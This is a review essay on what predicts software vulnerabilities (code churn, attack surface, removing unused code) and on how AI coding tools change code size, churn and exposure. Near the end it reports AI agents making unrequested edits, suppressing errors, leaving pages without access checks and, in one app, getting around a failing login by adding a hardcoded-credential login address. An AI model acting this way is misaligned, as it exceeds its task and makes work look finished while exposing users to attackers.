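Studies of individual changes avoid some of the problems of comparing whole files. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits that introduced them over 17 years. On average, these commits had more than twice as much churn as other commits, even after the researchers adjusted for lines of code. A commit was also twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code.

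Commits that introduce vulnerabilities would be larger than average even if every changed line carried an equal risk. Suppose a project has nine commits of 10 lines and one of 110 lines, for an average of 20 lines. If one random line contains a flaw, there is a 55% chance that it is in the large commit, and the expected size of the commit that introduced it is 65 lines, more than three times the average. Splitting the large commit would make each piece less likely to contain the flaw but would not remove the flaw. Splitting would help only if smaller changes were easier to write or review correctly, and a comparison of average sizes cannot show whether they are.

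Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* examined code changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, covering 2,465 binaries and about 45 million lines of code. Absolute measures of churn, such as the number of changed lines, explained about 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines. Eight relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of all lines, together explained 81%.

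Some of that gap arises because relative churn and defect density both divide by total lines. If two binaries each have 100 changed lines and one defect, but one has 1,000 lines in total and the other has 10,000, relative churn is 10% in the first and 1% in the second, and defect density is 1 and 0.1 per thousand lines. Both ratios are ten times as high in the smaller binary, although the amount of change and the number of defects are the same. The comparison also disadvantages absolute measures, because a count of changed lines would more naturally predict a count of defects than a density. The share of a binary's files that changed does not divide by lines, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with defect density, so relative churn probably does contain real information, though 81% likely exaggerates how much.

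These are also defects of every kind, and vulnerabilities are much harder to predict. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues used bursts of repeated changes to identify defect-prone components of Windows Vista, with precision and recall above 90%. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the standard measures to predict vulnerabilities in Vista, their best median recall was about 20%. In each of the five Chromium releases studied, none of the 20 files with the most bugs per line was among the 20 with the most vulnerabilities per line. A history of ordinary bugs may give little warning of a vulnerability, since a photo site can display captions correctly and still let a stranger read the private ones.

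### New code and the life of a flaw

If new and old code were equally good when written, the new code should have more flaws left, because people have had less time to find and remove them. Research on ordinary faults fits this. Nagappan and Ball describe earlier work by Graves and colleagues, whose best model of where faults occur gave the most weight to large and recent changes.

Camilo and colleagues report from their earlier work that vulnerabilities had been in the code for about two years on average before developers fixed them. If a project introduces vulnerabilities at a steady rate, the number present at any time settles at:

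vulnerabilities present = vulnerabilities introduced per year × average years until a fix

A project that introduces five security flaws a year and takes two years to fix each one has about ten at any time. If it starts producing new code twice as fast with the same flaw rate, the number climbs towards 20 over the next few years. Fixing flaws in one year instead of two would bring it back to ten. The rate at which code changes therefore matters even if a program never grows. A 10,000-line program whose developers rewrite half of it every year keeps acquiring new flaws, whereas one that nobody edits gains none, though a change elsewhere can expose flaws it already has.

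The two-year figure probably understates how long flaws last, because it leaves out those that nobody has found. Code also does not necessarily become safer with age. An image decoder that nobody has inspected for ten years may be little safer than when it was written.

Repairs can also introduce new flaws. In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) identified 76 cases in the image-processing program ImageMagick in which the fix for one vulnerability introduced another. In May 2018, for example, a developer made an area of memory one entry longer, but it was still too short for some images. The correct fix came 313 days, 1,094 commits and six releases later. The faulty repair changed a single statement, so a search for large commits would have missed it. In the four cases the researchers examined closely, unresolved issues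 often piled up around the time of the faulty fix, but four cases from one project are too few to show that the backlog contributed to the mistakes.

### Would the same hold for AI-written code?

People wrote almost all the code in these studies, most of it years before coding agents existed. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) argues that researchers need to repeat the classic studies on current data, because nobody knows how many of the findings, such as the link between churn and defects, still hold. Whether each link still holds will depend on what caused it.

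The effect of size should carry over to AI-generated code, because every extra line is another place for an error, whoever writes it. In Chromium, earlier work on new features usually predicted future vulnerabilities better than a history of ordinary bugs did. That probably carries over too, because a new feature, such as a new way to share albums, gives attackers something to abuse whether a person or an agent programmed it.

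Shin and colleagues suggest that code written in a hurry, perhaps just before a release, may be more vulnerable. The people who check an AI model's code still get tired before a deadline, even though the model does not. If an agent produces 2,000 lines a day and the developer can carefully review only 400, most of the code goes in with little or no human scrutiny. Churn could then predict vulnerabilities at least as well as before, because developers would be short of time to review code rather than to write it. Good automatic tests would weaken the link between churn and vulnerabilities.

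Churn can also be a sign of difficulty, and this is where the old correlation seems least likely to hold. Nagappan and Ball reason that files which people spend a long time changing may be complex and hard to modify correctly. But an agent can rewrite code with little effort, and Bock and colleagues point out that churn in AI-written code may reflect insufficient prompting instead of defects. If the photo site's developer has an agent rewrite the caption editor five times because the layout looks wrong, churn rises although the code was never hard to get right. If the agent rewrites the login code five times because its tests keep failing, the churn is much closer to the sign of difficulty it was with human programmers, but a count of changed lines doesn't distinguish the two cases.

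Vulnerabilities have also been linked to the number of people who change the code. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of the Red Hat kernel in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. In Vista, the number of a binary's past editors who had since left Microsoft had a correlation of 0.27 with its vulnerabilities, possibly because knowledge of the code left with them. If one agent takes over from nine developers, the count falls to one, but nobody may understand the file any more. An agent that starts each task with no record of the last one resembles the newcomers who were twice as likely to introduce vulnerabilities in Apache. An agent that first reads the whole file and its history may do better. In either case, the number of contributors listed for a file is no longer a good measure of how well anyone knows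 the code.

Even the record of changes is becoming less reliable. Many projects squash-merge pull requests, which combines all the commits in each one into a single commit. The five versions of the caption editor would then appear as one change containing only the last version. Bock and colleagues found at least one such merge in 39% of 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits. Measured churn also depends on how software compares two versions of a file. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), switching between comparison methods in the version-control program Git changes the measured churn of 1.7% to 8.2% of commits. If a team adopts agents and squash-merging in the same month, its recorded churn could fall even though its agents rewrite far more code than its programmers used to.

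Bock and colleagues propose measuring churn in projects with and without AI assistance, and with and without squash-merging. A security version of this study would also need to compare code within the same project, since projects differ in how many people use and attack them. It would also need to allow time for flaws to be found. If vulnerabilities still last about two years, many of the flaws that agents introduced in 2026 will not be found until 2028 or later, and counting them sooner will make the new code look safer than it is.

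## Do programs with more ways in have more vulnerabilities?

Within a program, the code closest to outside data tends to have more than its share of the known vulnerabilities. Researchers know much less about whether a program with 50 entry points has more vulnerabilities than a similar one with 20. A script can count the lines of code in thousands of projects, but Theisen points out in *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* that counting entry points has taken manual effort and expert judgment. Manadhata and Wing's metric is suited only to comparing similar systems. Nayak and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no study that had measured attack surfaces on computers in everyday use.

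Researchers have instead used crash reports, maps of which functions call which, records of real attacks, and experiments in which they removed code. Most of this work compares parts of one program, so it provides only indirect evidence about what happens when a program gains another way in.

### Crash reports as a map of exposed code

When a program crashes, the computer can record a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and shows which called which. If a visitor to the photo site uploads a damaged picture and the image decoder crashes, the trace might list the decoder, the resizing function that called it, and the function behind the upload form. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* treats all code in these traces as exposed, because a user's action has reached it. This includes indirect entry points such as the decoder.

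The method has four steps:

1. Collect the crash reports from a set period.
2. Pull the name of each file (or each binary) out of the traces and count how often it appears.
3. Mark everything that appears at least once as exposed.
4. List the files that developers changed to fix vulnerabilities in the same period, and see how many of them are marked.

On Windows 8, the method selected 48.4% of the binaries, and these had 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about twice what a random selection of that size would contain. Theisen, Krishna and Williams applied it to individual Firefox files in *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*. It selected 4,998 of 59,437 files (8.4%), including 282 of the 391 vulnerable ones (72.1%). About 5.6% of the selected files were vulnerable, compared with 0.2% of the others. Of the 969 files that appeared in at least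 140 traces, 16.7% were vulnerable. *Risk-based attack surface approximation*, a later study, found a weaker concentration in Firefox, with 73.6% of the vulnerabilities in 15.8% of the files.

### Exposed, or just busy?

The Firefox figures probably exaggerate the effect of exposure. Theisen and colleagues labelled a file vulnerable if a security fix changed it, so a flawed file that nobody edited during the period could not count as vulnerable. Many of the unlabelled files may have been inactive. The researchers also used software to build a decision tree that separated vulnerable files from the rest. It split the files first by whether at least three people had changed them, and then by crashes. The researchers suggest that the first split mainly removed files with no recorded changes.

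The files that appeared most often in the crash traces had also been changed often, by many people. The top file, part of the browser's JavaScript engine, had 708 changes by 49 people in under two years. All of the top ten files had known vulnerabilities and at least 14 authors each. The study did not measure file length, so the selected files may simply have been larger.

Crashes also attract attention from developers and, as Theisen notes, from attackers deciding where to probe. Code that crashes often, like code that is edited often, may therefore have more recorded flaws without having more flaws in total. The Firefox records also listed only the top file in each trace, which is usually where the crash happened, and left out the path that led there. In the photo-site example, they would have included the decoder but not the upload form. The Firefox result is therefore partly about unreliable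 code.

The Windows study offers some evidence that exposure helps predict vulnerabilities beyond what 29 other measures, including complexity, can predict. Running an existing model based on those measures on only the exposed source files raised its precision from 50% to 69% and its recall from 2% to 5%, though it still missed 95% of the vulnerable files.

### Distance from an entry point

A call graph is a map of which functions call which. In *Beyond the Attack Surface*, Munaiah and Meneely used call graphs to test whether vulnerable functions are closer to entry points than other functions are. On the photo site, for example, the decoder is two calls from the upload function. When a function connected to several entry points, they averaged its shortest distances to them.

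They applied it to 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and seven of Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. Vulnerable functions were closer to entry points than other functions in 15 of the FFmpeg releases and all of the Wireshark ones. The gap was mostly medium-sized in FFmpeg (at least 0.5 standard deviations) and large in Wireshark (at least 0.8). The gap was mostly small when they compared whole files instead of functions. Successive releases share much of their code, so these results are closer to two independent tests than to 23.

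Closeness to an entry point may partly reflect how central a function is in the program and how long it is. The researchers also measured the distance to exit points and to functions that make dangerous requests to the operating system, and all three distances had correlations of at least 0.97 with one another. Functions close to an entry point were therefore close to the others too, which suggests that the measure largely picks out central, heavily connected functions. Longer functions also tend to call more functions, and functions that call more functions tend to be closer to entry points.

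To account for size, Munaiah and Meneely started with a model that used only a function's length and its number of callers and callees. They compared it with a model that used distance and the chance that a random walk through the call graph from the entry and exit points would reach the function. With the second model, precision in Wireshark rose from 2.5% to 3.3% and recall from 53% to 60%. In FFmpeg, precision rose from 1.1% to 1.6%, but recall fell from 72% to 55%. The Wireshark result is better evidence that position matters beyond size, since both figures improved. Even in Wireshark, an inspector would have to read about 30 flagged functions to find one that was vulnerable.

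A developer can draw a call graph before release and see what a change connects, whereas crash reports accumulate only after people have used the flawed program, perhaps for a long time. Munaiah and Meneely point out that one new call deep inside a program can join two previously separate parts, changing the risk of functions that nobody edited.

### What attackers actually use

*Using Attack Surface Entry Points and Reachability Analysis to Assess the Risk* (Younis, Malaiya and Ray, 2014) uses a program's entry points and the paths leading from them to judge whether an attacker could exploit a known vulnerability. This helps developers decide what to fix first. But many reachable flaws are never attacked, so reachability alone does not predict how often attackers will exploit one.

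Nayak and colleagues found that attackers had exploited only about 15% of the disclosed vulnerabilities in the Microsoft and Adobe products they studied. The number of exploited vulnerabilities was also a poor guide to how many computers came under attack:

| Program | Vulnerabilities attackers exploited | Computers with the program that saw an attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 | 73 | 3.5% |
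| Internet Explorer 8 | 29 | 0.04% |
| Adobe Reader 9 | 29 | 24.2% |
| Adobe Reader 10 | 13 | 0.02% |

Reader 9 and Internet Explorer 8 each had 29 exploited vulnerabilities, but a computer with Reader 9 was about 600 times as likely to have that program attacked as a computer with Internet Explorer 8. Adobe added a sandbox to Reader 10 to limit what an attacker could do after taking over the program. The average number of Reader vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit on a computer each month then fell about a thousandfold. Reader 10 still opened documents from strangers, so the drop probably came more from reduced privileges than from fewer entry points. But Reader 10 was also newer and had other changes, and the study could not isolate the sandbox's effect.

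The number of openings closed can be a poor guide to the number of attacks prevented, as the Windows data show. Of the ten Windows vulnerabilities that attackers used most, six were in components that a user could turn off. Turning off those components would have prevented less than 1% of the attacks on the ten, because 17.9 million of the 18.1 million attacks used the flaw behind the Conficker worm, which was in a component that users could not turn off. Of the remaining attacks, it would have prevented 67.3%.

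These records cover attacks that security software blocked, so they show what attackers tried but not whether the attacks would have worked. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (Allodi and Massacci, 2017) also used data on real attacks from the security company Symantec, and found that the volume of attacks on a vulnerability depends on a trade-off between its impact and its complexity. This finding gives some support to Manadhata and Wing's decision to weigh damage against effort, though it applies to known vulnerabilities, not to entry points in general.

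### Taking code away

Experiments that remove code come closest to showing cause and effect, because researchers change the program themselves. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) removed unused code from four PHP web applications: phpMyAdmin (a database tool), MediaWiki (wiki software), Magento (online shop software) and WordPress (blogging software). They first located 69 known vulnerabilities in the source code. To simulate ordinary use, they turned 46 online tutorials into automatic scripts. They also used random clicking, a program that followed links, and a vulnerability scanner. They recorded which code ran and removed the rest, first only whole files and then individual functions as well.

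Removing unused files cut the code by 33.1% on average, and removing unused functions cut it by 46.8%. The researchers counted a vulnerability as removed only if all of its code was gone. They also tried eight working attacks on the versions without the unused code.

| Application | Known vulnerabilities | Removed with unused files | Removed with unused functions | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
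| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 | 1 of 2 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 2 |

Removing functions that the simulated users didn't need eliminated 27 of the 69 vulnerabilities, or 39%. It also removed 46.8% of the code, so the deleted code seems to have had somewhat fewer known vulnerabilities per line than the code that stayed. WordPress benefited least because most of its vulnerabilities were in core features, such as logging in and posting comments. Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues later found the opposite pattern in *Minimalist*. They removed an average of 18% of the code from 12 versions of four PHP applications, which eliminated 38% of 45 known vulnerabilities. Whether unused code is more flawed than the rest therefore seems to depend on the programs, the vulnerabilities and the method of choosing what to cut.

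Much of the excess code came from borrowed packages. In phpMyAdmin 4.7.0 they made up 82,604 lines, more than twice the size of the main program, and the experiment removed 88% of them. Some packages were developer tools that had no purpose on a public website. A flaw in one of these, PHPUnit, let outsiders run their own commands if a badly configured server exposed PHPUnit's folder. Turning a feature off does not always protect a site. Attackers exploited a WordPress donation plug-in even on sites that had disabled it, because its code was still on the server.

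Removing code also removes features. Amin Azad and colleagues reran their tutorials and random clicks, correcting their method until nothing called the missing code. This is a weak test because they had used the same scripts to choose which code to keep. Magento lost wish lists and its PayPal module, and phpMyAdmin lost the ability to export PDF files. A shop that took payments through PayPal would need that module. The researchers say they cannot claim that real users would never need the deleted code.

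Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, took a similar approach to the Linux kernel, which had more than 11,000 configuration options. They recorded which parts of the kernel ran on a web server and on a file server, then built a kernel for each server with only the features it needed. This reduced the attack surface by about 50% to 85%, and they found no loss of speed or stability under those workloads.

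Their measure of the surface depends on the attacker's privileges. They start with the functions an attacker can call directly and trace the calls from there, stopping at "barrier" functions, such as those that check for administrator rights. The same kernel therefore has a smaller surface for an ordinary user than for an administrator. On the photo site, a working login check would act as a barrier to strangers but not to members.

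Kurmus and colleagues argue that rarely used features are more likely to contain defects, because developers mostly fix what users report. Their example is a serious flaw in a type of network connection that few people used. They also warn that people test and inspect popular code more, so its flaws are more likely to be on record. If both are true, counts of known vulnerabilities would understate the benefit of removing unused code.

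### What one more entry point predicts

Removal experiments change a program's size and exposure together, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from closing entry points. A cleaner test would close entry points and leave the code in place, or open new entry points to existing code. Without such tests, nobody can say that each new entry point adds a certain number of vulnerabilities. The number depends mostly on the code behind the entry point.

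Suppose the photo site's developer makes one of three changes, and all code has the invented density used earlier, 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. A second web address for the existing search page adds almost no code and exposes no other code, so it adds close to zero reachable vulnerabilities. A new public page of 200 lines adds 0.1. A 20-line "Import album" button that lets outsiders reach 2,000 lines of old code for the first time adds about 1. Each change adds one direct entry point, but the button adds about ten times as many reachable vulnerabilities as the new page, with a tenth as much new code.

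Counting entry points also leaves out who can reach each one and how much access its code has. Anyone can upload a malicious album if the import button is on the public home page, but if only the developer can use the button, a stranger must first steal the developer's password or get past the login check. An attacker who exploits an importer that can write only to a temporary folder might spoil some uploads. If the importer runs with full control of the server, the attacker could get every private photo.

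## Does AI make programs larger and change them faster?

Young projects usually gain a burst of new code when they adopt an AI tool, but mature open-source projects have not clearly grown faster since coding agents arrived. Size and churn are both linked to vulnerabilities, but to measure AI's effect on either, researchers have to estimate how much code developers would have written without AI.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

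Suppose the photo site's developer adopts an AI editor in June, and the code written each month rises from 1,000 lines to 1,500. Over the same period, similar sites without the editor go from 1,000 lines to 1,200. The difference-in-differences estimate of the editor's effect is the photo site's increase minus the similar sites' increase, or 500 − 200 = 300 lines a month. Researchers often compare ratios instead, which here gives 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more code than expected without the editor.

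The method assumes that without the editor, the photo site would have changed as the similar sites did. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed in similar ways before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible. But if the developer adopted the editor in order to rebuild the site, this check would not reveal the problem, and the estimate would include all of the rebuild's code as an effect of the editor.

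### A short burst that leaves code behind

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 GitHub projects that had saved a Cursor settings file and took the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that showed no sign of Cursor but had the same main programming languages and similar past activity. The data ran from January 2024 to August 2025.

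In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the increase disappeared after two months. Averaged over the period after adoption, they added 28.6% more lines, with no clear change in the number of commits. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42%, and both stayed higher.

A temporary burst of added code can have lasting effects, because added lines are counted per month, while warnings are counted across all the code that has accumulated. Suppose the 10,000-line photo site normally adds 500 lines a month and deletes 200. If it adds 2,000 lines in one month, still deletes 200, and then returns to its usual pace, the program stays 1,500 lines larger than it would have been (15% of its original size) unless somebody removes the extra code.

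The warnings cover reliability and maintainability as well as security, and it is unclear whether they rose faster than the code did. In a second model, which tracked how the measures affected each other from month to month, codebase size explained most of the rise in warnings, and Cursor had no detectable effect of its own. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. But the 30% estimate also adjusts for lines of code, so the two models' results conflict on whether projects that adopted Cursor had more warnings than expected for their size.

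In the second model, doubling the warnings cuts later additions by about half, which suggests that accumulated problems also slow a project down. This cannot be the main reason the burst faded, because cancelling the gain would take about five times as many warnings or three times the complexity. He, Miller and colleagues think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects did keep adding more code than expected in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, but developers may also be more likely to edit their settings in busy months.

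### Autonomous agents and the first Copilot

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The results depended on whether a project already used an AI editor. In 401 projects with no trace of one, lines added rose by 77% on average and stayed well above the expected level for six months. In 117 projects that already had one, lines added fell by 6%, but the standard error is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. This is therefore weak evidence that agents add little once a team has an AI editor. Warnings rose by 18% to 19% and complexity by 35% to 43%, though the rise in warnings was clear only in the projects with no trace of an AI editor.

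The 77% may be too high. The study included only adopters with at least ten pull requests from agents, so it could have excluded projects that tried an agent and then became inactive, while keeping comparison projects that became inactive. Agarwal and colleagues also found some differences in warnings and complexity between adopters and comparison projects before adoption, which they call concerning. Among adopters, the median project that had used an AI editor earlier had 423 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), against 68 for the others, and popular projects may be slower to merge agents' code.

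The oldest tool in these studies is the preview version of Copilot, which GitHub launched in June 2021 with support for five languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C#. Lines added rose by 17.7%. Developers also made 2.4% more commits to pull requests they had already submitted, for the same number of pull requests. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so anything else that raised these measures more in Python projects than in Java projects that year would look like an effect of Copilot.

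| Study | Tool | Data | Lines added | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Copilot preview | 2020–2022 | +17.7% | +4.1% (uncertain) |
| He, Miller and colleagues | Cursor | 2024–2025 | +28.6% | +2.6% (uncertain) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, no earlier AI editor | 2024–2025 | +76.6% | +36.3% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, after an AI editor | 2024–2025 | −6.3% (uncertain) | +3.1% (uncertain) |

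In the first three rows, lines rose by more than commits, which suggests commits got larger. The estimates are higher for agents than for Copilot, but the studies differ so much in how projects were chosen that better tools may not be the reason.

### Fifty mature projects

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no such surge in older software. They compared versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026 of 25 Java and 25 Python projects, all of which had adopted agents by 2026. The median project dated from 2015 and had about 62,000 lines of code.

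If anything, projects grew more slowly after 2024. The median Java project grew by 7.3% a year between 2021 and 2024 and by 6.1% a year between 2024 and 2026. The median Python project grew by 8.7% and 8.5% a year over the same periods. The number of files also grew much more slowly after 2024 in both languages. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

The table gives medians for activity in the three months before each copy, and for the vulnerabilities that a static-analysis tool flagged.

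| | Java 2021 | Java 2024 | Java 2026 | Python 2021 | Python 2024 | Python 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per day | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Lines added per day | 79 | 105 | 119 | 55 | 46 | 68 |
| Lines removed per day | 43 | 35 | 63 | 20 | 34 | 15 |
| Flagged vulnerabilities per 1,000 functions | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Java projects became more active, but again the changes were not statistically significant. In a project with 3,800 functions, the number of flagged vulnerabilities would have fallen from about six to five in Java and risen from none to about three in Python. A newer version of a project could easily gain or lose that many for reasons unrelated to AI. The density of "security hotspots", pieces of code that the tool marks for a person to review, moved the other way in each language, rising from 5.2 to 5.9 per 1,000 functions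 in Java and falling from 18.3 to 12.1 in Python.

The total number of vulnerabilities can grow even if their density is stable. If the number of functions in a Java project grew at the median rates that Marchezan and colleagues report, the project would have about 40% more functions by early 2026 than in 2021. Even with the lower density, it would have about a quarter more flagged vulnerabilities. Most of that growth happened before the agents arrived.

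### Inside companies

Company code has grown faster, at least where researchers have been able to study it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

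The company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, or roughly 23% a year. The number of repositories rose from about 500 to more than 1,000, so the average repository shrank from 8,000 lines to 6,500 or less. Much of the growth therefore seems to have come from new repositories.

AI probably explains only part of the increase in output. He, Agarwal et al. compared developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same months. They estimated that output had increased 2.09-fold overall by April 2026, and that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The estimate for AI assumes that output rises steadily with accumulated use, but busy developers accumulate more use anyway, so it may overstate AI's effect. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

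Review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers reverted changes about as often as before, but reverts are a poor measure of security flaws, which can go unnoticed for years.

Other companies report more dramatic figures. Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and company disclosures. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization whose AI-generated code went from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase in the rate. Neither figure shows how much code the companies would have written without AI, or how much of the AI-generated code they kept.

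### Why the results differ

The age of the projects probably matters most. The median Cursor project was about 520 days old and had three contributors. A burst of 2,000 lines adds 20% to a 10,000-line photo site but only about 3% to a 62,000-line program. The business-software company is a better test, because the same developers worked on old and new code with the same tools. Adopting AI raised their output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

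The studies also measure different things. Marchezan and colleagues had no comparison projects without agents. If their Java projects would otherwise have slowed to 5% growth a year as they aged, growth of 6.1% would be an increase due to AI. The Cursor study has a comparison group, but many of those projects may have used Copilot or a chatbot, so it measures the effect of adding Cursor to the tools developers already use, not the effect of AI as a whole.

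Adding lines faster doesn't necessarily make a program grow faster. In the Java projects, the median number of lines removed per day rose from 35 in 2024 to 63 in 2026, while the median number added rose only from 105 to 119. Subtracting one median from the other is a rough method, but it suggests that net growth fell from about 70 lines a day to 56. The three-month windows could also have missed a burst in the middle of 2025.

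Newer tools don't easily explain the disagreement, because the data on mature projects are the most recent and show the least sign of faster growth. At the business-software company, AI users did not clearly gain more than colleagues who didn't use AI after any of three major model releases. But by the last release, only 36 developers still worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

Measurements of how soon AI-written code changes once it is in a project depend even more on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* finds that the same code from Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to change sooner. Results also differ widely between projects. In one, developers or agents later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines that humans had written. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. *From Conversation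 to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Popescu and colleagues that found more churn in agents' contributions after they were merged.

### The same task, written by a model and by a person

Real pull requests don't reliably show whether AI writes longer code, because agents and people take on different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from Claude and Devin are larger than people's, Copilot's are smaller, and Cursor's are about the same size. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), 34% of 41 sampled AI commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of 58 human commits, which is about 14 commits in each group.

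In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 18 current models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python problems that developers had already fixed. Among solutions that passed the tests, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for program code alone. The 2.33 figure may overstate the difference, because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes.

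The researchers then checked whether each block of code was necessary by removing it and rerunning the tests. They found that 11% of the agents' blocks and 14% of the developers' could be removed without making the tests fail. But ordinary tests miss some useful behavior. When the researchers added a check for that behavior, the agents had more unnecessary code than the developers, by 4.5 percentage points. So it is unclear whether agents or developers write leaner code. Models also differ. Gemini 3.7 Flash left about 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task as Sonnet 5, although the two solved almost the same share of tasks.

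In further tests, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved, for example by suppressing an error. If an agent fixing the photo site's upload form also makes it ignore errors from the image decoder, a damaged file that used to stop the process may now get through. Reviewers therefore have to read the unneeded code as carefully as the fix.

*Refine After Generation* (2026) reports that successful AI repairs touch more files than the developers' fixes, and that the median repair is 44% higher on a measure of branching. In a small fix, one extra condition can make a difference of that size. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two AI models to judge why some AI solutions are longer than the human ones. The judged causes were wordy code in around 60% of these solutions, work beyond the task in 50% to 65%, and overly defensive code in 20% to 30%.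 Work beyond the task is the most worrying for security, since it could include a feature that nobody asked for. But the percentages are based on the judgments of two small models, and they cover only solutions that were longer than the developer's.

### How much of the new code faces an attacker

On SWE-bench Verified, much of what agents add never runs on a live system. Goel and colleagues counted all test edits and all unneeded blocks as "extra edits". Tests made up 61% of these, documentation 13%, comments or formatting 5%, and program code the remaining 21%. The tests may make the program safer, since they caught 68% of the small errors the researchers planted in the code. However, attackers can sometimes reach testing code, as the flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit showed.

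The proportions depend on the type of task. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly involve building features, program code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. Agents that build whole features may therefore add more extra code to the running program than agents that fix small bugs.

Small projects may also get far fewer tests. Fang and colleagues studied 1,240 open-source projects whose developers published their conversations with AI tools. On average, 44% of the files changed in AI-related commits were source code, 15% were documentation and only 3% were tests. The benchmark tasks come from established projects that already have tests for an agent to imitate or extend, which many small projects lack.

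Another 3.5% of the changed files were configuration files, and 2% were dependency lists. Those shares are small, but a one-line configuration change can open a port to the internet, and adding one dependency can bring in thousands of lines of third-party code.

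## Does AI-written code add entry points, dependencies and permissions?

Nobody appears to have published a count of a program's entry points before and after AI changed its code, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that AI enlarges the attack surface mainly by putting new applications online and by leaving open pages that should require a login. It does not show that agents add packages to established projects faster than people do.

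Some new exposure is unavoidable. If the photo site's developer asks an agent for a way to reset a forgotten password, the site needs a page where members request the reset and another where they set a new password, whether an agent or a human writes the code. But the agent might also create a web address that lists every member's email, use it to test the feature and leave it in place. That address is unrequested exposure, which means entry points, dependencies or permissions that a change adds but its task did not need.

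### Web addresses and missing access checks

In most web frameworks, one line of code can connect a web address to a function. The code that checks who may use that address is usually separate, and the page works for the developer without it. An AI agent that tests only whether a feature works won't detect that the check is missing.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 live web applications written almost entirely by AI agents. They ran four AI audits of each application's code, tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and had two researchers confirm every flaw. In 64% of the applications, visitors could see or do something they should not have been able to.

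In one application, the agent wrote a check for a secret key and applied it to a new group of web addresses but left 11 older ones open. In another, the login code contained a note to add password verification later, and the application went online without it, so anyone could log in by typing a member's email address. In a third, the agent got around an error in the real login by adding another login address with a fixed username and password.

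Only the special login address is a new entry point. The other two mistakes made existing entry points easier to use, which can matter as much. Under the weights from the mail-server study, a function that needs no login counts three times as much as the same function behind a user login. An agent could therefore enlarge the attack surface considerably without adding a web address.

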